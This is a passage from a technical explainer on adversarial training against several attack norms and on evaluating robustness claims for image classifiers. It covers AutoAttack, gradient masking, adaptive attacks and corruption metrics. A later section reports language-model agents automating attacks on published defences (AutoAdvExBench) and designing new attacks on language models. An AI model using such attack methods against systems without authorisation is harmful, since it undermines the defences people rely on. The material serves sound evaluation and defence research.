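    δ_2 ← δ + α_2 · g/‖g‖₂, projected onto the L2 ball
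    δ_1 ← δ + an L1 step on the k largest entries of g,
          projected onto the L1 ball
    δ ← whichever of δ_∞, δ_2 and δ_1 gives the highest loss
update θ on x + δ
```

The three moves share one gradient, so MSD needs fewer backward passes than three separate attacks. The steepest L1 step changes only one of the 3,072 values, so ten steps could change at most ten. The L1 move therefore changes k values at each step.

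Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one norm at random for each batch and runs only the attack for that norm. If the norms are equally likely, its expected gradient is the same as AVG's up to a constant factor, for the reason given earlier when discussing splitting a batch between losses. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also draws one norm per batch, either L∞ or L1.

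Croce and Hein's extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) leaves out the L2 attack and picks L1 or L∞ for each batch. When fine-tuning a network that is already robust in one norm, it favours the norm with more errors:

probability of L1 = e₁ / (e₁ + e_∞)

where e₁ and e_∞ are running averages of the error under each attack. If the errors are 92% and 52%, about 64% of batches get the L1 attack.

Croce and Hein timed all five on the 18-layer network, for which an epoch of L∞ training took 151 seconds.

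| Procedure | Attack used for each update | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| AVG | All three | 479 |
| MAX | The worst of three, for each image | 466 |
| MSD | One attack that chooses among three moves | 306 |
| SAT | One of three, for each batch | 161 |
| E-AT | L1 or L∞, for each batch | 160 |

The computation for AVG and MAX grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) argues that PCGrad has the same drawback, because it needs a gradient from every attack at each step.

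### Why L1 and L∞ training also covers L2

E-AT can leave out L2 attacks because of the geometry of linear classifiers. If a straight decision boundary does not cross the L1 ball or the L∞ ball around an image, it also does not cross their convex hull. The hull contains every weighted average of points in the two balls, so it fills the gaps between the balls.

The same result follows from the weights. A linear classifier with margin m resists both attacks if ε_∞‖w‖₁ and ε₁ · max|w_i| are both below m. The sum of squared weights is at most the largest weight times the sum of the weights' sizes, so

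‖w‖₂² ≤ max|w_i| · ‖w‖₁ < m² / (ε₁ε_∞)

An L2 attack of radius r can lower the margin by up to r‖w‖₂, so the classifier resists every L2 attack up to r = √(ε₁ε_∞). For ε₁ = 12 and ε_∞ = 8/255, this radius is 0.61. The exact calculation gives 0.618, which is above the usual test radius of 0.5. The union of the two balls, without the gaps between them, contains an L2 ball of radius only 0.219.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the prediction by fine-tuning a network with several pairs of radii that had the same product. Robustness to L2 attacks was similar for all pairs, although the L2 radius covered by the two balls alone varied from 0.13 to 0.44. As expected, the shortcut fails when the L2 radius is well above √(ε₁ε_∞). At an L2 radius of 1.5, *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports 25.5% accuracy under L2 attacks for E-AT and 35.7% for MAX, which trains on L2 attacks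 directly.

### Accuracy against the union of attacks

Union accuracy counts an image only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. It can be much lower than each separate score, as in this made-up example:

| Image | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
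| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

If the same three images had survived every attack, the union would have been 60%. Some papers use "union" differently. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of L∞ and L2 accuracy, which would be 60% for this classifier.

These results are for 18-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at the usual radii. The RAMP row comes from Jiang and Singh, and the other rows come from Croce and Hein.

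| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 only | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 only | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
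| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

The union is close to the lowest separate score in almost every row, unlike in the made-up example, so the images classified correctly tend to be the same under all three attacks. Compared with L∞ training, MAX raised the union by about 38 points but lowered L∞ accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.6. SAT and AVG got nearly identical scores, as expected from their shared objective, but SAT took a third as long.

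MSD's advantage over MAX is less clear than it first seemed. Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD on CIFAR-10, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX, but Croce and Hein found that MSD and MAX performed about equally well. MSD may still be easier to tune. When Maini and colleagues searched over settings on MNIST, about 40% of MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of MAX runs exceeded even 40%.

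Gradient masking also occurred on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained on all three norms learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which does protect against small L∞ changes. L1 and L2 attacks can push a pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD gets no signal that doing so would help. Gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%.

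For large networks, brief fine-tuning is the practical option. Croce and Hein fine-tuned a wide residual network, already trained against L∞ attacks, with E-AT for three epochs. Union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised a small transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. The starting network must already be robust in some norm, because fine-tuning an ordinary network gave poor results.

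Published networks generally need training against several kinds of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 points below their L∞ accuracy. The L∞-trained models it examined closely were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

### RAMP and later methods

Jiang and Singh noticed that fine-tuning an L∞-robust network on L1 attacks destroys much of its L∞ robustness within one epoch. RAMP tries to preserve it. For each image it computes an L∞ attack and an L1 attack, and minimises

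CE(worse of the two) + λ · KL(p_∞ ‖ p₁)

where p_∞ and p₁ are the predictions under the two attacks. The KL term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, and it pulls the L1 prediction towards that correct answer. For other radii, RAMP pairs the two norms whose balls have the largest volume.

When training from scratch, RAMP also runs an epoch of ordinary training for each adversarial epoch, starting from the same parameters. It compares the two updates layer by layer, discards the ordinary update in layers where they conflict, and mixes the rest into the adversarial update.

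With λ = 5, RAMP's lead over MAX in the table is 0.6 points, about the size of the variation between runs. With λ = 2, the two tie on union accuracy at 44.0%, but RAMP has better clean accuracy, 82.1% against 80.4%. RAMP's gains are larger in fine-tuning. It reached 53.3% on a large CIFAR-10 network, compared with 51.6% for E-AT, and 29.1% on the small ImageNet transformer, compared with 23.4% for E-AT. Croce and Hein reported 26.7% for E-AT on that transformer, so the gap there may be smaller. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on weight statistics to RAMP and reports higher union accuracy at two other sets of radii.

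*Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses several specialised versions of a few layers, and a small router selects one for each input. To create these versions, they train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, look for a curve of robust networks between the two sets of parameters, and take the layers from points along it. Union accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.2% and 35.8% for MSD.

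The router gives attackers another target. Zhang and Wang designed an L∞ attack that steers an image to the L1 specialist and makes that specialist fail. Accuracy under this attack was 14.6% on CIFAR-100, below the reported union accuracy. If the attack used the standard radius and the figure is for the whole model, the true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, and the model no longer beats MSD on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the attack was 38.2%, still above MSD. Using more specialised layers on ImageNet-100 raised accuracy under the usual L∞ attack from 42.0% to 47.5% but cut accuracy under the steering attack to 15.7%.

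### How concentrated L1 attacks must be

An L1 attack can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same budget. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to each colour value. On ordinary networks, the attacks worked almost as well without large changes. In all 18 combinations of network, dataset and attack, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, with a median of 97%. For one attack on an ImageNet network, a cap of only 4/255 was enough, which is within the standard L∞ radius.

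Results varied more among adversarially trained networks. Against an L∞-trained transformer on CIFAR-10, the L1 version of AutoPGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, up to 64/255. This is consistent with L∞ training protecting against small changes spread over the image but not against large, concentrated ones. However, another L1 attack lost no success against an L∞-trained ImageNet transformer under a cap of 4/255, so the result also depends on the attack. For training, an L1 attack that can concentrate its changes is the safer choice.

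Some of these attacks were also far from optimal. One attack on an ImageNet transformer succeeded on 78.8% of images with a cap of 32/255 but only 63.5% without a cap, even though every change allowed under the cap was also allowed without it.

### Patches and attacks absent from training

Croce and Hein also tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks that were not used to train any of the networks. Three were sparse attacks, which changed a few pixels (L0), a patch, or a frame around the picture. The other five used adversarially chosen fog, snow, stripe-like noise, elastic stretching and JPEG damage.

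| Training | L0 | Patch | Frame | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 8.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 7.3% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| L1 only | 40.9% | 41.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| MAX | 35.1% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 15.3% |
| E-AT | 39.5% | 37.7% | 30.5% | 15.9% |
| Perceptual (PAT) | 23.3% | 37.9% | 21.7% | 8.0% |

L1 training helped most against patches, which, like L1 attacks, make large changes to few pixels. These are accuracies under particular attacks, not guarantees like PatchCleanser's. E-AT's accuracy against the union of all eight attacks is about half its lowest accuracy against any one of them, so different attacks defeated different images. Robustness to ordinary corruptions is no substitute for robustness to attacks. One network that Jiang and Singh tested had 91.1% accuracy on common corruptions but 0% against a similar union of unseen attacks.

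Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), in the last row, replaces the list of norms with a distance meant to match human vision. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, pass two images through a network, normalise the outputs of its layers, and join them into one long list φ. The distance, called LPIPS, is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Training then minimises the worst loss over all images within a fixed distance of x. There is no simple projection onto this set, so the attack maximises the loss minus a penalty for any distance over the limit. In a study with online participants, the distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed seven kinds of attack.

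On ImageNet-100, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) reached 32.5% accuracy against the union of L∞, L2, JPEG, spatial distortion and recolouring attacks, without training on any of them. L2 training reached 12.3%, and training on one of the five attacks, chosen at random for each update, reached 0.9%. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where PAT scored 21.9% against the union and 82.4% on clean images, while MAX, which trained on all four test attacks, scored 21.4% and 84.0%. A second version of PAT reached 27.8% against the union, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%.

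PAT is not robust to all the changes it is meant to cover. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack left the best ImageNet-100 network with 2.4% accuracy. PAT is not meant to cover patches, because people can see them. This helps explain why it did well on Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks but scored only half as high as E-AT on Croce and Hein's, although the two networks in that comparison also had different architectures.

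Defended models do worse as the range of attacks widens. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 of them on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. Attackers can also combine the kinds of change a model was trained on. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ attacks and on small rotations and shifts. It classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker could choose either one, but only 56.0% when the attacker could mix a weaker version of each.

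## Testing a claim of robustness to attack and corruption

Many of the accuracies reported so far came with a doubt about the test. Some attacks took too few steps, some test corruptions resembled the training noise, and some baselines used a different architecture. Testing in a fixed order prevents most of these problems:

1. Choose one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network's parameters) using validation images, and freeze it.
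2. Train baselines with the same architecture, data and compute.
3. Measure clean accuracy.
4. Run AutoAttack for each norm in the threat model and look for signs of gradient masking.
5. Design an attack against this particular defence.
6. Measure corruption accuracy, including on corruptions unlike anything in training.
7. Measure accuracy as a growing share of the image is hidden.
8. Work out the sampling error before comparing any two numbers.

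### One checkpoint and a fair baseline

Because of robust overfitting, a network's most robust epoch is often not its most accurate one on clean inputs. If a table takes robust accuracy from the peak and clean accuracy from the last epoch, it combines results from two different versions of the network. Both accuracies should come from the same frozen checkpoint, which should include the preprocessing and any masks or noise that the classifier applies at test time.

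Comparing a new method with ordinary training shows how much clean accuracy it loses, and comparing it with plain PGD training with early stopping shows how much robustness it adds. Matching compute matters because gains from longer training can be mistaken for gains from a better method. Wu and colleagues' large transformer gained 2.8 points of robust accuracy just from training for five times as many epochs. Many papers leave out the ordinarily trained baseline, so Bunzel had to substitute related networks in *VanillaBench*.

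### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD has settings that a researcher can choose badly, such as the step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks that use the same settings for every network. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four.

The first attack is AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. This exposes networks that look robust only because an earlier attack used a poor step size.

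Cross-entropy has a weakness of its own. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The next attack therefore runs AutoPGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the network's raw class scores z before it turns them into probabilities. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, the basic form of the loss is

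DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Suppose the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct. The DLR is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the predicted class and the DLR unchanged, but the probabilities of the wrong classes fall below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR and targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.

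FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. It treats the nearby decision boundary as flat, steps towards it, and succeeds if the final change fits within the radius. Because it doesn't maximise a loss, it can succeed on images where both versions of AutoPGD fail.

Square Attack needs only the network's output scores. It changes the colours of randomly placed squares in the image and keeps each change that helps the attack, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with it in the usual way.

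Four of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show why testing a defence with one attack isn't enough. Level-set control and bilateral training are variants of adversarial training, and k-WTA, mentioned earlier, suppresses all but the largest activations.

| Defence | Reported | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
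| Level-set control | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack hardly lowered the level-set network's accuracy from its clean value of 81.30%. On k-WTA, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack was the most effective attack.

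AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than ten points. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but it can still overestimate robustness. According to *Auto-ART*, a later attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from the RobustBench leaderboard because AutoAttack is unreliable on them: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They also added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The k-WTA network triggered this warning, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut the network's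 accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Signs of gradient masking

Several cheap checks can reveal that an attack is failing for the wrong reason.

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to find a harmful change, so it should do at least as well.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker does and more.
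- Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited radius. At an L∞ radius of 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other.
- Accuracy rises when the radius grows, even though the larger ball contains every change in the smaller one.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a limited radius can be enough to expose a fault. An L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that radius. They also suggest plotting the loss at every attack step for a single image. If the attack's progress is erratic, a smaller step may fix it.

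Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network is robust. A network with catastrophic overfitting easily passes the comparison of one-step and iterative attacks, because PGD destroys its accuracy while FGSM barely affects it. The checks also don't measure how robust a network is. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that its CIFAR-10 networks pass five such checks, but on ImageNet its method reached 32.91% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 43.43% for PGD training. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) reports that its networks pass four checks, which rules out the crudest masking but doesn't show how accurate they would be under AutoAttack.

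### Gradient masking in TRADES

Even a standard training method can fail these checks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Some runs turned out normally and others did not:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
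| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network is about half as robust as the other one, but it scores better on clean images and under PGD, so anyone who picked a run by those two columns would choose it.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of penalty weight β and batch size, at a learning rate of 0.1:

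| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With β = 3 and a batch of 128, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented the problem in all ten runs. The usual weight of β = 6 is therefore fairly safe, but a sweep over smaller weights can produce misleading results at the settings that appear to reduce clean accuracy the least.

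A likely cause is the TRADES penalty on the gap between predictions for clean and attacked images. The network can close the gap by making its loss surface so jagged that PGD can't find the harmful input changes. In some epochs, the unstable network was more accurate on attacked training images than on clean ones.

Li and colleagues detect this with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved elsewhere in the ball. Ignoring clipping, for an L∞ ball and a gradient g at the current change δ, it is

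FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ

In the earlier linear example, FOSC computed with the gradient of the margin instead of the loss is 0.44 at the random start, exactly the remaining drop in margin, and 0 once PGD has reached the worst corner. A sudden jump in FOSC during training means that PGD has stopped converging. One remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

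### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires a new adaptive attack whenever the defender changes the defence.

How the attacker should adapt depends on the defence. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws. If it includes a step without useful gradients, such as JPEG compression, the attacker runs the real step to compute the output but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) did this for JPEG compression of web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. There were only 60 test cases, but the confidence intervals (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%) are far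 apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

If the defence includes a detector, the attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) defends CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and tests the defence with an attack that adds a penalty for triggering the detector. On ImageNet, accuracy was 39.6% with no penalty, 27.2% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 34.7% with a weight of 1. The heavier penalty weakens the attack because it puts more weight on avoiding the detector than on changing the classifier's answer. Testing only one weight could have overstated the defence's robustness, so even an adaptive attack needs tuning, and the lowest accuracy should be reported.

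Researchers often think they have run an adaptive attack when they haven't. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose papers had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) broke another defence, Sabre, by fixing one line of its code. Sabre's designers replied that they had left attacks on their specific defence to future work, and had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the best standard attack for each image, a definition that almost any evaluation would meet.

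*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which defences are proposed and then broken, continuing for more than a decade. It counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, though the method lowers accuracy on clean inputs and transfers poorly to other threat models.

### Attacks carried out by AI agents

Language-model agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded couldn't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. The agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed radius of the originals. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

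The results in the last two rows come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, later in 2025:

| Agent | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty came from untidy code. In the earlier tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. The agents also often struggled to convert a defence into a form with usable gradients, which human attackers find hard too.

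The success criterion is somewhat crude. It would label Li and colleagues' regular TRADES network as broken, with 20.3% robust and 53.6% clean accuracy, although the network's robustness is genuine. PGD training in Croce and Hein's table, at 44.04% and 87.14%, would narrowly avoid that label. Some of the defences may work, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

These agents are several model generations old, so 37% is best read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. In *Claudini*, a more recent study of language models rather than image classifiers, agents designed new attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones. Having an agent attack a new defence is a cheap test to add, as model fees in the first experiments were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A successful attack disproves the robustness claim, but a failed one is only weak evidence for it, because the benchmark's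 agents also failed on most of the research code, including several defences that published attacks had already broken.

### Mean corruption error

RobustBench scores corruptions by plain accuracy, averaged over types and severities. ImageNet papers often use mean corruption error instead, which Hendrycks and Dietterich defined relative to AlexNet. For a corruption type c, with E for the error rate at each severity s,

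CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c(network) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

The mean corruption error is the average of CE_c over the fifteen types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%.

Suppose network A has errors of 25%, 33%, 43%, 56% and 68% at the five severities of a noise corruption, and AlexNet has 78%, 85%, 93%, 96% and 98%. The sums are 225 and 450, so A's corruption error for noise is 50%. Adding brightness as a second type, and a second network B, gives these invented results:

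| | Noise error | Brightness error | Average error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Network A | 45% | 30% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Network B | 54% | 22% | 38% | 48.3% |

A makes fewer errors on average, but B has the lower mean corruption error. That metric divides the error on each corruption type by AlexNet's, which gives more weight to the types on which AlexNet made fewer errors. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore counts as much as one and a half points on noise. Reporting both scores, with a breakdown by corruption type, avoids arguments about which is right.

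A network can also lower its mean corruption error just by becoming more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which subtracts the network's clean error from each of its error rates on corrupted images, does the same for AlexNet, and then divides the network's results by AlexNet's.

### Corruptions that resemble the training data

Training on noise looks best when the test set also contains noise, as Kireev and colleagues' results showed. Such overlap can be harder to spot when the training augmentations and test corruptions have different names. In *On Interaction between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how similar augmentations and corruptions were by comparing their effects on a network's internal features. Networks did better on corruptions that were similar to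 one of their training augmentations.

ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Several training methods that had done well on ImageNet-C had substantially higher error on the new set. A method that improves results on both sets has probably taught the network something general. If it improves results only on ImageNet-C, the more likely reason is that its edits to the training images resemble that set's fifteen corruptions.

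Networks trained on billions of web pictures have already seen many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed images, so ImageNet-C no longer tests them on anything unfamiliar. *LAION-C* (2025) replaces ImageNet-C's fifteen corruption types with six artificial distortions that are rare even in web data, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other images. The best networks matched or beat the best human participants on it, so their robustness doesn't come only from having seen the test corruptions before.

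An evaluation should list every change made to images in training, including pretraining, and report results on related test corruptions separately. ImageNet-C-bar is the natural second test for a network trained on ImageNet alone, while LAION-C suits networks trained on web data.

### Occlusion curves

Accuracy with half the image hidden measures robustness at only one level of occlusion. Two networks can be equally accurate with 50% hidden and differ greatly with 20% hidden, which may be the level that matters in use. A better test hides 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the patches and plots accuracy against the share hidden. It should use the same masks for both networks, with several random draws per image, and plot separate curves for scattered patches and for a single block of the same total area.

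Testers should repeat each curve with several fills, such as black, the average colour, random noise and pieces of other photographs. Suppose a network scores 70% when half the patches are replaced with grey, 67% with noise and 20% with black. The same information is missing in all three cases, so the black squares themselves must be causing the lower score, as they probably did for Naseer and colleagues' residual network. A network trained with grey masks should also be tested on at least one fill that wasn't used in training. Pieces of other photographs are the hardest fill because they add evidence for a wrong class.

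All these curves are averages over random masks. If the threat model lets an attacker choose what to hide, the plot should also show accuracy under the worst mask for each image.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √0.00025, or 3.1 percentage points. Testing on ten times as many images cuts the margin by a factor of about three. For the difference between two equally accurate networks tested on separate samples of the same size, the margin is larger by a factor of √2.

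| Accuracy | One network, 1,000 images | One network, 10,000 images | Difference, 1,000 images | Difference, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±3.1 | ±1.0 | ±4.4 | ±1.4 |
| 75% | ±2.7 | ±0.8 | ±3.8 | ±1.2 |
| 95% | ±1.4 | ±0.4 | ±1.9 | ±0.6 |

Many published gains are smaller than this margin. *Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network* (2022), for example, reports that lowering a confidence threshold in TRADES training adds 0.4 to 1.0 points under AutoAttack. Each row of the table compares a gain from an earlier section with the margin for 10,000 images.

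| Comparison | Gain in points | Margin | Outside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse over Wu and colleagues' transformer | 0.31 | 1.2 | No |
| Lower confidence threshold over TRADES | 0.4 to 1.0 | 1.4 | No |
| RAMP over MAX, union accuracy | 0.6 | 1.4 | No |
| Mo and colleagues' two masks, ViT-B | 0.97 | 1.4 | No |
| Wu and colleagues over Bartoldson and colleagues | 1.26 | 1.2 | Barely |
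| CutMix over crops, both with weight averaging | 3.06 | 1.4 | Yes |

On 1,000 images, even the CutMix gain would fall within the margin of 4.4 points.

The margins are too wide when both networks are tested on the same images, because the images that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better. If, out of n images, b are misclassified only by the first network and c only by the second, the margin for a small difference is about 1.96 · √(b + c) / n. If MeanSparse and the transformer disagreed on 600 of the 10,000 images, the margin would shrink to 0.48 points, still more than their gap of 0.31. Authors could settle many close comparisons by publishing the result for every image.

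A gain within the margin of error may still be real if it recurs. Perturbation masking helped all ten of Mo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. If each result were an independent coin flip, that would happen about once in a thousand times.

CIFAR-10-C contains 750,000 images, but they are 75 versions of the same 10,000 photographs, so the margin of error is much wider than it would be for 750,000 independent images. These formulas also don't cover variation between training runs. Li and colleagues trained two TRADES networks that differed only in their random seed, and their AutoAttack accuracies were ten points apart. Three to five runs per method give a rough idea of this variation.

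### Auditing a results table

Suppose a paper claims that a new method improves robustness to attacks, corruptions and occlusion and raises clean accuracy. The method trains on one-step attacks, Gaussian noise, blur and grey patches. All the networks have 18 layers, the attacks have an L∞ radius of 8/255, and every column uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Square Attack | CIFAR-10-C | Half hidden, grey |
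|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.0% | 49.5% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 52.0% |
| New method, epoch 60 | 85.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | – | – |
| New method, last epoch | 91.5% | – | – | 83.9% | 81.0% |

The paper reports the new method's robust accuracy from epoch 60 but its best clean accuracy from the last epoch, by which time robust overfitting may have removed much of the robustness. Every result in the method's row of the table should come from the same checkpoint.

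Square Attack also lowers the new network's accuracy more than PGD does, which is a sign of gradient masking. The network's robust accuracy is at most 47.9%, so its 8.8-point lead under PGD disappears. Both networks need to be tested with the full AutoAttack, and the new one with an adaptive attack as well.

The corruption score has a different fault, which is that seven of the fifteen corruption types in CIFAR-10-C are noise or blur, and the new method trained on both. Suppose the new method scores 89.0% on those seven types and PGD training scores 74.0%, while on the other eight they score 79.5% and 77.5%. The new method's overall lead of eight points would then shrink to two on unfamiliar corruptions, even though its network is 7.5 points more accurate on clean images.

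The results support the claims about clean accuracy and occlusion. At the last epoch, the new network leads by 7.5 points on clean images and 29 points on half-hidden ones, both far more than the sampling error. An occlusion curve with other fill values would show whether the network can handle missing regions in general or only grey squares.
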